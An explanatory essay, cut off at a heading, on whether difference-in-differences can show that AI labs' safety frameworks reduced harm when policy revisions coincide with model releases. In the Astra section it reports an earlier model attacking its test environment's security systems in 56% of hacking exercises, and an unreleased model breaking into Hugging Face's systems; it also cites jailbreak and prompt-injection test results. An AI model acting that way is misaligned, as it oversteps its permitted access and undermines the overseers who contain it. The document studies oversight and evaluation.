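# Difference-in-differences as a test of whether an AI lab's safety policy changed its deployed models, when policy and model changed together

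## Safety policies, model upgrades and the difference-in-differences method

AI labs, the companies that develop the most capable artificial intelligence models, began in 2023 to publish policies on how they would keep those models from causing severe harm. Over the same period they repeatedly replaced the models behind their products, which makes it hard to tell what a policy achieved. If a lab adopts a policy and its chatbot then gives users fewer harmful replies, the policy may be the reason, but a better model released in the same weeks could produce the same fall. Difference-in-differences, a statistical method that economists widely use to evaluate laws and programmes, may help separate the two effects. It compares the change at the lab that adopted the policy with the change over the same period at labs that did not. Whether it can isolate the policy's effect using public data depends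 on what the policy is, what users encounter in the product, and several assumptions that the calculation does not test.

### Safety frameworks

A safety framework is a document in which a lab publishes which dangerous capabilities it tests for and which safeguards it then applies. Safeguards include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering what users type and what the model returns, and banning accounts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, an independent evaluator of AI models.

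Most of these documents rest on conditional commitments, in which the lab promises to apply a certain safeguard if a model has a certain capability. Anthropic (2026), looking back on two and a half years of its policy, gives an example: if a model's knowledge of biology could help someone create a dangerous weapon, the company should introduce stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. Anthropic grouped its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-3 deals mainly with chemical and biological weapons used by people with fairly modest resources and expertise. The company left ASL-4 and above largely undefined because it could not yet tell what safeguards much more capable models would need.

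The original policy also committed Anthropic to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, as the research centre GovAI recounts in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. A February 2026 rewrite separated what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. In the July 2026 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic commits to maintaining or improving its ASL-3 protections, but not to following the industry-wide recommendations unilaterally.

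OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each of three areas of capability, which are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before it releases the model. At the Critical threshold, the obligations start during development. In August 2026, after internal tests of Astra, then an unreleased model, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability. According to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company tightened its security controls, extended monitoring to all uses of Astra as an agent, and paused any internal work with the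 model that did not yet meet the new controls.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Each is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to create a path to severe harm. The lab also sets alert thresholds to warn staff before a model reaches one of these levels. When a model trips an alert, staff assess how close it is to the level and draw up a response plan. Most plans centre on deployment mitigations, such as safety training and monitoring, and on security mitigations that protect the model's weights (its learned numbers) from theft. Staff then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

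Labs' safety frameworks use similar terms but differ in content. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks, but capability thresholds and conditions for halting deployment in only nine each. A researcher who coded each lab as simply having or lacking a framework would treat different policies as the same.

Safety frameworks also cover a narrow range of harms. OpenAI counts a harm as "severe" only if it kills or gravely injures people in their thousands, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review with contributions from over 100 experts, found that most frameworks concentrate on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour, with less emphasis on harms such as non-consensual intimate imagery. Many of the harmful replies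 that ordinary users encounter therefore probably fall outside a framework's scope, so a count of all harmful replies could stay flat even if the framework worked as intended.

### The model and the deployed system

Bengio and colleagues define a model as a computer program that processes inputs to perform tasks such as prediction or generation, and a system as one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat interface. Users interact with the deployed system, which consists of the model and its standing instructions, filters, tools and account rules. A model upgrade replaces the model with a new or retrained one and may leave the rest of the system unchanged.

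Safeguards sit in different parts of this system. Anthropic's *Reflections on our Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) describes a plan for ASL-3 with several layers: training that shapes the model's behaviour, classifiers (separate models that detect misuse) at several stages of a conversation, and a process for patching jailbreaks (tricks for getting round safeguards). OpenAI similarly distinguishes between a model that refuses to help, monitoring that catches malicious users the model did help, and access limited to people OpenAI has reason to trust.

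Whether a safeguard is built into the model affects when a lab can change it. A lab usually changes a model's tendency to refuse requests by retraining it, so the change reaches users in a model upgrade. The lab can turn on a filter or tighten an account rule at any time without changing the model. OpenAI's framework accordingly covers some changes that involve no new model, such as allowing customers to fine-tune an existing one (train it further for their own purposes).

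If-then safety policies tend to bring stricter safeguards and model upgrades together, because higher capability triggers the safeguards and capability rises when a lab has a new model. Both may then reach users at once. Statisticians call it aliasing when two causes always occur together, so that researchers can measure only their combined effect.

Anthropic judges that its policy changed what it built. By its own account, it developed increasingly accurate input and output classifiers to comply with the ASL-3 standard, and it activated the ASL-3 safeguards for relevant models in May 2025. Anthropic is well placed to know, but it also has an interest in the answer. For a framework to reduce harm, it has to lead to a safeguard that the lab would not otherwise have introduced, the safeguard has to change how the deployed system behaves, and the new behaviour has to reduce harm. Anthropic's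 account bears on the first of these steps. A researcher using difference-in-differences skips the intermediate steps and estimates how much harm changed after the framework took effect, compared with how much it would have changed anyway.

### How difference-in-differences works

The simplest difference-in-differences test needs one measure of harm, two periods and two groups. In an invented example, Lab A adopts a safety policy and Lab B does not. A researcher counts harmful replies per 10,000 conversations at both labs, before and after Lab A adopts the policy.

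| Invented example | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab A (adopts the policy) | 20 | 12 | −8 |
| Lab B (does not) | 18 | 15 | −3 |
| Difference between the changes | | | −5 |

Difference-in-differences uses all four numbers. Lab B's rate fell by 3 without the policy, so the researcher assumes that Lab A's would also have fallen by 3, from 20 to 17. It fell to 12 instead, so the estimated effect is −5. Someone who looked only at Lab A would credit the policy with the whole fall of 8. Someone who compared the two labs only in the second period would find a gap of 3 and miss the fact that Lab A started from a higher rate.

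The figure of 17 is a counterfactual, the outcome that Lab A would have had without the policy, so nobody can observe it. Callaway (2022) describes recovering it as the key challenge of the method in *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation*, a review of recent work. The method is usually used to estimate the average effect on the treated, meaning those that adopted the policy. The −5 is therefore an estimate of the policy's effect on Lab A. It doesn't predict the effect on Lab B, whose users and existing safeguards may be quite different.

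Reading −5 as the effect of the policy takes three assumptions. The central one is parallel trends: without the policy, both labs would have changed by the same amount. No anticipation means that the policy had no effect at Lab A before the date of adoption. No spillover means that Lab A's policy had no effect at Lab B. One formula shows what each of them contributes:

(A₁ − A₀) − (B₁ − B₀) = τ + g − a − s

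Here A and B are the observed rates at the two labs, with 0 for the period before and 1 for the period after. The true effect of the policy on Lab A in the second period is τ (tau). The trend gap, g, is the change in Lab A's rate that would have occurred without the policy, minus the same change for Lab B. The term a is any effect the policy already had on Lab A in the first period, and s is any effect it had on Lab B in the second. Under the three assumptions, g, a and s are all zero, so the left-hand side equals τ.

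Small failures of the assumptions can put the estimate far from the policy's true effect. Suppose Lab A released a better model in the same month, and that model alone would have lowered its rate from 20 to 14. Lab A would then have improved by 6 without the policy while Lab B improved by 3, so g is −3 and the policy's true effect is only −2. An unnoticed model upgrade can thus make a policy look more effective than it was. Early action by Lab A and imitation by Lab B can both hide part of the policy's benefit. If Lab A installed some of its new filters before the official date and they lowered its "before" figure by 1, then a is −1 and the true effect is −6. If Lab B copied the filters and cut its own rate by 2, then s is −2 and the true effect is −7.

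Anthropic hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top" by encouraging other labs to adopt similar ones, and it reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within a few months. Labs that imitate the policy can no longer serve as an untreated comparison group.

Parallel trends is a weaker requirement than similarity. Lab A may have a rougher set of users than Lab B and a permanently higher rate of harmful replies, and the subtraction removes that fixed difference. Callaway explains that, under the model economists most often use to justify the assumption, units may choose the policy because of their fixed characteristics or the outcomes they expect under it. But their choice cannot depend on unmeasured influences that vary over time and would have changed the outcome even without the policy. An if-then framework comes close to violating this condition,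 because the lab tightens its safeguards when its models become more capable, and greater capability can itself raise or lower harm.

The assumption also depends on the scale of measurement. Lab B's rate fell by 3 points, or one sixth. If Lab A's rate would have fallen by one sixth rather than 3 points, its counterfactual is 16.7 and the estimate shrinks to −4.7. The difference is small here because the labs start from similar rates, but it could decide the result if one lab started at 20 and the other at 2.

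Data from only two periods cannot show whether the labs were following parallel trends before the policy. If data from several earlier periods show that they were, the parallel trends assumption is more credible, though this does not guarantee that the trends would have stayed parallel without the policy. If the earlier trends diverge, researchers can calculate how large a departure from parallel trends the finding would survive, and compare it with the departures seen before the policy. Callaway does this for state minimum wages and teenage employment in the United States, and finds moderate departures in the years before the wage changes. That analysis could use many states, clear legal dates and official statistics, and equivalents are harder to find for AI labs.

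### The premises of the argument

To conclude from a calculation of this kind that a safety framework reduced harm, one needs five premises:

1. The policy change is definite and dated.
2. Its timing can be separated from the timing of other changes, model upgrades above all.
3. The comparison group shows what would otherwise have happened at the adopting lab.
4. Researchers measure harm the same way throughout, at every lab and in every period.
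5. There are enough independent units to judge whether the result could be due to chance.

If the date of the policy change is missing or unclear, the researcher is unsure which observations belong under "before". This problem arises with safety frameworks because labs revise them. Anthropic lists nine versions of its policy up to July 2026, and any of them might count as the policy change. The method of measurement also has to stay the same. If Lab A redefines "harmful" between the two counts, or begins to catch replies that it used to miss, then 20 and 12 are counts of different things.

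The premise about chance is easy to underrate because AI products generate so much data. A million conversations at each lab would measure all four rates in the table very precisely, but the comparison would still be between one lab with the policy and one without, since every conversation at a lab shares that lab's model, rules and news events. Rates at any lab drift for reasons unrelated to policy, and nobody can tell from a single pair of labs whether a gap of 5 is unusual.

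If Lab A adopted its policy and upgraded its model together, and Lab B did neither, −5 may still be a sound estimate of the combined effect of the policy and the upgrade, which a regulator or customer might want to know. A change in one lab's definition of harm partway through is a worse problem, because then −5 has no clear meaning.

### Evidence that frameworks and safeguards work

Such a study would address a gap in the existing evidence. Bengio and colleagues call the effectiveness of safety frameworks uncertain. Outsiders have rarely assessed whether labs comply, partly because most frameworks are recent, public information is scarce and no standardised external audits exist. They cite a study that found companies had fulfilled earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Incident reporting and monitoring are too limited to show how much current practices reduce risk. The Australian Department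 of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025), which summarises an earlier instalment of the same review, likewise describes implementation as mixed and the commitments as hard for outsiders to verify.

More auditing would not necessarily fill the gap. Anthropic has committed to commissioning an outside review of its adherence to the policy about once a year, but the review is to cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". It could establish whether the company published its risk reports on time, but not whether publishing them reduced harm.

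Individual safeguards have a better record, though much of it comes from tests. Bengio and colleagues rate content filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, but note that some attacks defeat them. They also reproduce developers' figures on prompt injection, an attack that plants instructions in material an AI system reads. The success rate of these attacks within ten attempts fell across major models released between May 2024 and August 2025, but remained relatively high. Each figure is for a different model, tested shortly after its release, so the series shows an improvement but not how much of it came from the models and how much from the protections around them. The same difficulty arises on a larger scale with safety frameworks.

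Test results can also be a poor guide to actual use. In their review, Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well on standard benchmarks as more reliable models did. Bengio and colleagues consider greater access to data on real deployment and use relevant to judging how robust safeguards are in practice. Difference-in-differences would also need such data.

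### Whether a direct study exists

A limited search of preprints found no study that applies difference-in-differences to a lab's safety framework, so there is no known estimate to compare against. Such a study may still exist in a journal or be unpublished.

Research on the frameworks has tended to examine the documents themselves, as in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025). *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) analyses what OpenAI's document requires, encourages and allows, and argues that a policy is unreliable if it lets the chief executive override safety recommendations. Textual studies like these cannot show what happened to harm, but they do help in interpreting an estimate. If a framework leaves a lab free to carry on as before, adopting it may not change what the lab does, and an estimate of zero would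 then be correct.

The closest empirical work is *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026), which proposes a way to compare AI-related harm between two periods, usually consecutive ones. Incident databases provide a lower bound on the harm. An estimate of exposure, roughly how widely people used the systems, helps distinguish systems that became more harmful from those that only became more common. In a case concerning conversational AI, the estimated number of incidents rises from one period to the next, but this alone does not show that the systems became riskier. The framework labels a case "Unclassifiable" when the data are too limited for any conclusion.

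Adjusting for exposure improves on counting incidents, which is why the invented example uses harmful replies per 10,000 conversations. However, the comparison is between periods, not between labs with and without a policy. In the example, it would measure Lab A's fall from 20 to 12 but, without Lab B, would not show that the rate might have fallen by 3 of those 8 points anyway.

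## What the policy change was and when it happened

At least three dates could divide "before" from "after" for a safety framework: the day the lab publishes the text, the day it takes effect inside the company, and the day a resulting safeguard reaches users. These dates can be months apart. The researcher also has to establish what changed on the chosen date, which is difficult because labs describe their revisions incompletely.

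### Publication, effect and arrival

Anthropic published an outline of its planned ASL-3 safeguards on 15 October 2024, the day version 2.0 of its policy took effect. It first deployed them 219 days later, with the model Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025, according to *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* (Crouse, 2025). If the safeguards lowered some relevant harm by 4 per 10,000 conversations from the day they were deployed, a researcher who dated the policy to October 2024 and averaged over the following year would estimate a reduction of only 1.6 per 10,000. The safeguards would have been running on only 146 of those 365 days.

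In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under the ASL-3 standard and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under the older ASL-2 standard, so even then the ASL-3 safeguards did not cover every new Claude model.

A policy can also take effect before it is published. In March 2026 Anthropic published a revised policy on how staff report breaches of its framework, after releasing the revision internally in February. For frameworks themselves, California has since January 2026 required large developers to publish any material modification, with a justification, within thirty days (Zhu, 2026, *Silent Revision*). Even a delay within that limit can put a change in the wrong month in monthly data.

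OpenAI began wider monitoring of Astra on 7 August 2026, before it changed its written policy. Eleven days later, it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would rework its framework to bring such safeguards together. A study that dated the policy change by the framework's next version number would count this stricter practice as untreated.

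Model releases can be staggered too. OpenAI launched Astra for a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, and paying ChatGPT customers were to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). So for part of that month, some users had the new model and its safeguards while others had neither.

The right date for the policy change depends on the outcome being measured. For harmful replies, it is the date the safeguards were switched on, because a filter has no effect before then. For a lab's decisions about what to train or delay, the date may be earlier than when the policy formally applies, since staff prepare for rules they expect to trigger. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not need the stricter ASL-3 protections,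 but the company started work on them in anticipation of models that might.

### Three questions about one policy

A date does not settle what the study is estimating. At least three quantities could go by the name "the effect of the policy":

- The combined effect is the difference that the policy and the model upgrade make together.
- The effect with the model held fixed is the difference that the policy's safeguards make to one particular model.
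- The full effect is the difference between what users experience and what they would have experienced if the lab had never adopted the policy. It includes the policy's influence on which models the lab trains, delays or releases.

The invented example of Lab A and Lab B shows how much these can differ. Lab A ended with 12 harmful replies per 10,000 conversations. The expected rate was 17 with neither the policy nor the new model, and 14 with the new model alone. Suppose the policy led Lab A to spend two extra months training this model to refuse harmful requests. Without the policy, the lab would have released a version that refused fewer of them, with a rate of 16.

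| Quantity | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Combined effect | New policy and new model, against neither | 12 − 17 = −5 |
| Effect with the model held fixed | The new model with and without the filters | 12 − 14 = −2 |
| Full effect | What users got, against what they would have got without the policy | 12 − 16 = −4 |

A little notation shows how the last two are related. Let Y(p, m) be the rate of harm with policy p, which is 1 if the policy is in force and 0 if not, and model m. Let M₁ be the model that the lab releases under the policy, and M₀ the model it would have released without one. The full effect then has two parts:

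Y(1, M₁) − Y(0, M₀) = [Y(1, M₁) − Y(0, M₁)] + [Y(0, M₁) − Y(0, M₀)]

The first bracket is the effect with the model held fixed, 12 − 14 = −2. The second is the part of the effect that comes from the choice of model, 14 − 16 = −2.

Researchers who worry about model upgrades may want to adjust for model version by comparing only conversations that used the same model. This removes the second bracket. The effect of Lab A's extra training is then attributed to the model instead of the policy, so the estimate is −2 when the policy's full effect was −4. The adjusted figure would be right for an engineer deciding whether to keep the filters, but it would mislead a legislature deciding whether to make frameworks compulsory, which would need the full effect.

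The part of a policy's effect that comes through changes to the model may be large. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company delayed parts of Astra's development and release while it strengthened protections, including training the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In tests with jailbreaks seeking help with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. OpenAI also gave both models very hard hacking exercises, with its production safeguards switched off, to see whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56% of tests, and Astra in none.

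The production safeguards were off during the hacking exercises, so the improvement must come from the models, and adjusting for model version would attribute it to the upgrade. It is uncertain how much of the improvement is due to OpenAI's framework. The company might have trained Astra in much the same way without one, since it had strengthened its cyber safeguards with each launch since February.

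A delay can also make the policy's effect worse. If Astra gives fewer harmful replies per conversation, each week of delay left users with a model that refused less often. But Astra is also much better at finding and exploiting security flaws, so the same delay may have kept a more dangerous tool from attackers. Both count toward the policy's full effect, and refusal rates alone can't show which was larger.

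Some safeguards change which model answers a query, so it is unclear what holding the model fixed would mean for them. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with safeguards that send queries on some topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. A researcher who sorted conversations by the model that answered would file the redirected conversations under Opus 4.8 and miss what the safeguard did.

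What a difference-in-differences estimates depends partly on the comparison lab. If Lab B keeps its old model throughout, as in the table, the estimate is the combined effect. It would be the full effect only if Lab B upgraded its model just as Lab A would have done without a policy. Lab B's trend would then give a predicted rate of 16 for Lab A instead of 17.

### What changes between versions

Labs' own summaries do not reliably show what changed in a new version of a framework. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected 43 framework files from twelve developers, including nine that developers had replaced without changing the version label, and traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions. A commitment is any statement that ties the developer to a practice, whether it says "must", "may" or something in between. A change counts as material if it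 alters, for example, what the commitment covers, what triggers it or how strongly it binds.

For eight of the pairs, the developer published an account of the revision, such as a list of changes or an announcement. Zhu found that for 252 of 392 material changes (64%), someone who read only that account would not learn both that the commitment had changed and in which direction. The figure falls to 30% under a more lenient standard, where the account only has to mention the type of commitment affected. The other four pairs are from xAI, which develops the Grok models and published no account of its revisions.

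Zhu also found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments (75%) weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Under the strict standard, developers left 70% of these weakenings unidentified, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

A new version of a safety policy can be looser than the one it replaces. If harm fell after a revision that mostly loosened the text, the cause was probably something else, such as a better model, but a researcher who had read only the lab's announcement might credit the revision. First adoption is different because the lab goes from no published commitments to some, but this happens only once per lab.

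Version numbers are a poor guide to how much a policy changed. Anthropic's move from version 2.2 to 3.0 materially changed 60 of the 69 existing commitments that Zhu traced and added 26. Its move from 3.0 to 3.1 left 56 commitments unchanged, weakened four and added one. Counting each revision as one policy change would give the two equal weight.

It can be unclear whether a framework changed much. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, says most of OpenAI's framework dates to December 2023. But in Zhu's coding, the April 2025 revision materially changed 32 of the original 41 commitments, and weakened, removed or relocated 30 of those 32. Both descriptions could be fair if the structure stayed the same while the details changed.

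A policy can change without getting a new version number. In March 2025, Meta replaced the file for version 1.1 of its policy but kept the label. The old file covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones, while the new file covered only those that exceed them. Zhu counts this change as material, but a researcher relying on version numbers would miss it.

A language model did most of the coding behind Zhu's figures, which is a serious limitation. A Claude model from Anthropic made the first pass over all 710 commitments. Zhu then checked 244 of them individually and accepted the other 466 after spot-checking 45; the spot-check led to one change. Later checks, also by Claude models, prompted a second look at 249 commitments. No other person coded the texts independently, and Anthropic is one of the twelve developers under study.

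The lenient figure is less reliable than the strict figure or the share of weakenings. It fell from 53% to 30% as Zhu revised the codes, because many changes moved from "silent" to "partly announced". When two other Claude models were given a sample of fifty commitments, they disagreed with the final codes on that same boundary so often that agreement fell below the usual threshold for even tentative conclusions. The revisions moved the strict figure only from 67% to 64%, and the share of weakenings from 77% to 75%. A coding rule that counts a change in both directions as a weakening raises that share, but it is still 70% without these mixed cases. It therefore seems safe to conclude that most traced changes loosened the text.

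A lab can weaken the wording of a safety commitment and still run the same filter. The filter can also become less effective without any change to the wording. Zhu measured the documents, so a difference-in-differences study would still need to find out what happened to the deployed system.

Frameworks also differ in how much they contain. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest with 34%, Cohere's lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would score 54%. The scores measure written commitments, so a lab whose framework contains little may still run strict safeguards. But the date such a framework was published may mark little change in the lab's practice.

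The same assessment found that most labs use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development. This makes the full effect in particular harder to measure. If a lab delays a model under a rule that also allowed it to go ahead, an outsider can hardly tell whether the policy caused the delay or managers would have chosen it anyway.

### What an average means when the policy has many parts

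Researchers could account for differences between frameworks by replacing "has a policy" with a score, such as the percentages above, but an estimate of how much harm falls for each additional point can be misleading. In *Causal Inference for Aggregated Treatment*, Caetano, Caetano and colleagues (2025) study treatments that add up several components, such as the hours a child spends on homework, music lessons and sports. Researchers usually estimate the effect of one more unit of the total and treat it as an average of the components' effects. Caetano and colleagues prove that the weights in that average are not unique and can be negative, even if an experimenter assigns the treatment at random.

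Negative weights come from comparisons in which the total goes up while one of its components goes down, which Caetano and colleagues call incongruent comparisons. For example, a child who does music and sports has more activities than a child who only does homework, but does less homework.

A study that counts the components of a safety framework can get the direction of their effect wrong. Suppose that a rule on pausing development lowers harm by 5 units, a filter by 2 and a public risk report by 1, and that these effects add up. If a lab's framework has only the pause rule, and the lab replaces that rule with the filter and the risk report, the framework goes from one component to two, but the reduction in harm falls from 5 units to 3. The study would find that an additional component raises harm by 2 units, although every component lowers it.

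Anthropic's February 2026 policy revision dropped the company's unilateral commitment to pause but introduced Frontier Safety Roadmaps and regular Risk Reports. OpenAI's April 2025 update was also mixed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (OpenAI, 2025) promised "stronger requirements" for minimising the risks the company still tracked, but *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reported that OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. A measure that pooled manipulation with biological misuse could show no change even if the update had affected both, because the effects could cancel out.

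When researchers can observe the components, Caetano and colleagues recommend restricting the analysis to congruent comparisons, in which one component increases and the rest stay the same. In their application to children's activities and skills, incongruent comparisons made up at least 30–40% of the weight in some estimates, and removing them roughly doubled the estimated effects. There are few congruent comparisons among safety frameworks. Only one of Zhu's twelve pairs differs by a single material change, and that pair is two drafts that xAI published ten days apart.

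When the components are hidden, Caetano and colleagues suggest estimating other quantities instead of the effect of "one more unit". A natural choice here would be the effect of one named version of a framework compared with having no framework. This effect has a clear meaning for the lab that adopted that version, but it does not show which component caused the effect or whether another lab's framework would do the same.

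### Framework dates and model releases

The dates of the frameworks themselves are well documented. Zhu lists every public version with its date. These dates match Anthropic's own version history for all nine versions of its policy, and the cover dates of OpenAI's two versions, OpenAI (2023) and OpenAI.

| Lab | Framework versions and dates |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1.0 (19 Sep 2023), 2.0 (15 Oct 2024), 2.1 (31 Mar 2025), 2.2 (14 May 2025), 3.0 (24 Feb 2026), 3.1 (2 Apr 2026), 3.2 (29 Apr 2026), 3.3 (26 May 2026), 3.4 (8 Jul 2026) |
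| OpenAI | Beta (18 Dec 2023), 2 (15 Apr 2025) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.0 (17 May 2024), 2.0 (4 Feb 2025), 3.0 (22 Sep 2025), 3.1 (17 Apr 2026) |
| Meta | 1.1 (3 Feb 2025), 2 (7 Apr 2026) |
| xAI | Drafts (10 and 20 Feb 2025), first full version (20 Aug 2025), revisions (30 Dec 2025, 30 Jun 2026) |

The next table pairs policy dates at Anthropic and OpenAI with nearby model releases. Each gap is an upper bound on the time to the nearest release, because a release missing from the table could be closer. The table leaves out Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, so it doesn't show how close their policy revisions came to a release.

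| Policy date | Model release close by | Gap in days |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 8 |
| Anthropic 3.0, 24 Feb 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6, 17 Feb 2026 | 7 |
| Anthropic 3.1, 2 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview (selected companies only), 7 Apr 2026 | 5 |
| Anthropic 3.2, 29 Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, 7 Apr 2026 | 22 |
| Anthropic 3.3, 26 May 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 2 |
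| Anthropic 3.4, 8 Jul 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5, 30 Jun 2026 | 8 |
| OpenAI 2, 15 Apr 2025 | GPT-4.1, 14 Apr 2025, and o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 1 |
| OpenAI's decision to rewrite its framework, 18 Aug 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, 3 Sep 2026 | 16 |

All eight policy dates fall within about three weeks of a release. OpenAI published its revised framework in April 2025, on the day between two launches. Anthropic launched Sonnet 5 on 30 June 2026 and says it restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July after an interruption. Version 3.4 of its policy took effect on 8 July. Monthly data could not separate these events.

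Gaps this short can occur even if labs don't time their revisions to coincide with launches. If a lab releases a model every 60 days, any date is at most 30 days from the nearest release, and a date picked at random is 15 days away on average. In general, with a release every L days, the largest possible gap is L/2 and the average is L/4.

Labs now release models even more often than that. OpenAI's launches from GPT-5.1 in November 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026 came between 28 and 56 days apart, so no day in that period was more than 28 days from a launch. The Anthropic releases listed for 2026 came 33 to 51 days apart, so a random date would be about 11 days from the nearest release on average. The company's five policy revisions that year were about 9 days from the nearest release on average. With so few revisions, that difference is not evidence that Anthropic timed them deliberately.

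Whatever the cause of the short gaps, they make it hard to measure a trend on both sides of a policy date. That requires a period without other changes, and a window of two months before and after would nearly always include a model release. Anthropic's later policy revisions also overlap in this way, since versions 3.0 to 3.4 came out 27 to 43 days apart and the period after one version is the period before the next.

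### Why if-then rules tie safeguards to new models

Frequent model releases can by themselves explain why changes to a framework's text coincide with new models. Safeguards are more closely tied to new models, because if-then rules require them when a model crosses a capability threshold. If a new model stays below the threshold, the lab has no new obligation, and users get the upgrade without new safeguards. A lab that follows its rules closely will therefore seldom introduce a major safeguard while its models are unchanged.

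Anthropic applied its ASL-3 standard to Opus 4 without having determined that the model required it. Under its policy, the standard also applies when the company cannot yet show that a model is sufficiently far below the threshold, and the company may err on the side of caution. Anthropic acted when it did because a more capable model was coming.

The classifiers released with Opus 4 target only assistance with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Their start date and scope are known, so they are a more definite policy change than any version of the policy text. But a researcher who used them would still have to separate their effect from that of the new model, which was released on the same day.

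Version 2.2 of the policy, which took effect eight days earlier, narrowed the ASL-3 security standard by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats it had to withstand. Within about a week, Anthropic had loosened one part of its written policy, switched on its strictest safeguards so far and released its most capable model. "The May 2025 policy change" could therefore refer to either the loosening or the stricter safeguards.

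Astra's release followed the same sequence as Opus 4's, with more steps in between. Within 27 days of first warning about the model, OpenAI announced a rewrite of its framework, concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, and released it with stronger safeguards. Astra's capability prompted nearly all of these decisions.

Besides capability, OpenAI cited a security incident in which another of its unreleased models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When a policy follows an incident, the period before the change is unusually bad, and the number of incidents would probably have fallen afterwards even if the lab had done nothing. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute that fall to the policy.

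Greater capability can bias the result in the other direction. A model that crosses a threshold can, by definition, give more help to someone who wants to cause severe harm. If its safeguards work as intended and keep harm at the old level, a difference-in-differences may show no effect, because the safeguards arrived together with the risk they offset.

A few policy dates do not depend on a new model, which makes them more useful to a researcher. Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's board, the power to request outside reviews of the company's risk reports. By Anthropic's account, version 3.1 mainly clarified wording. Neither revision introduced a filter or changed how a model responds, so there is little reason to expect either one to affect harm to users.

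Labs make other policy changes to meet legal deadlines. xAI revised its policy on 30 December 2025, two days before California's transparency act took effect. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, its Frontier Governance Framework, to explain how its practices fit the new rules in California and the European Union. Legal deadlines don't depend on when a lab trains a better model, but they apply to many labs at once, which leaves few unaffected labs for comparison.

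## Why two changes made at the same time cannot be told apart

Anthropic's ASL-3 safeguards and Claude Opus 4 reached users on the same day, so their effects are hard to separate. Statisticians encountered the same problem in crop experiments in the 1940s. Their account explains why more data of the same kind cannot solve it, and what could solve it instead.

### Aliases in designed experiments

Suppose a farmer wants to know how nitrogen and potash each affect wheat yield. A complete experiment has four kinds of plot: neither fertiliser, nitrogen only, potash only, and both. To save money, the farmer uses only plots with neither and plots with both. If the fertilised plots yield more, the farmer knows that the two together helped, but either one could have caused the whole increase.

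*Recent developments in the design of field experiments* (1946) states that an experimenter who tests only a fraction of the possible combinations gives every effect one or more "aliases", and cannot tell which of them caused a difference in yields. Wu (2018), in *A fresh look at effect aliasing and interactions*, traces the concept to work by Finney in 1945. In Wu's definition, each effect has a column of plus and minus signs, one for each run of the experiment, and two effects are aliases if their columns are identical. Wu's example has four factors, A to D, and uses eight runs instead of the full sixteen. The column for the interaction of A and B (how far the effect of one depends on the level of the other) is the same as the column for the interaction of C and D, so the experimenter can estimate neither.

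Designers accept aliasing because they can choose which effects share a column. With five or more factors, they can arrange for the main effects (those of single factors) to be aliased only with complicated interactions, which can often be ignored safely. Wu notes that designers never alias two main effects with each other, because neither could then be interpreted. A lab that introduces a policy and a model upgrade together does alias two main effects, because its record has periods with neither change and periods with both, but none with only one.

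According to Wu, experimenters usually resolve aliasing either by judging from background knowledge that one of the aliased effects is probably negligible or by doing further runs. Wu's own method separates some aliased effects without new runs, but it works by redefining interactions, so it doesn't help when both effects are main effects.

### The algebra for a policy and an upgrade

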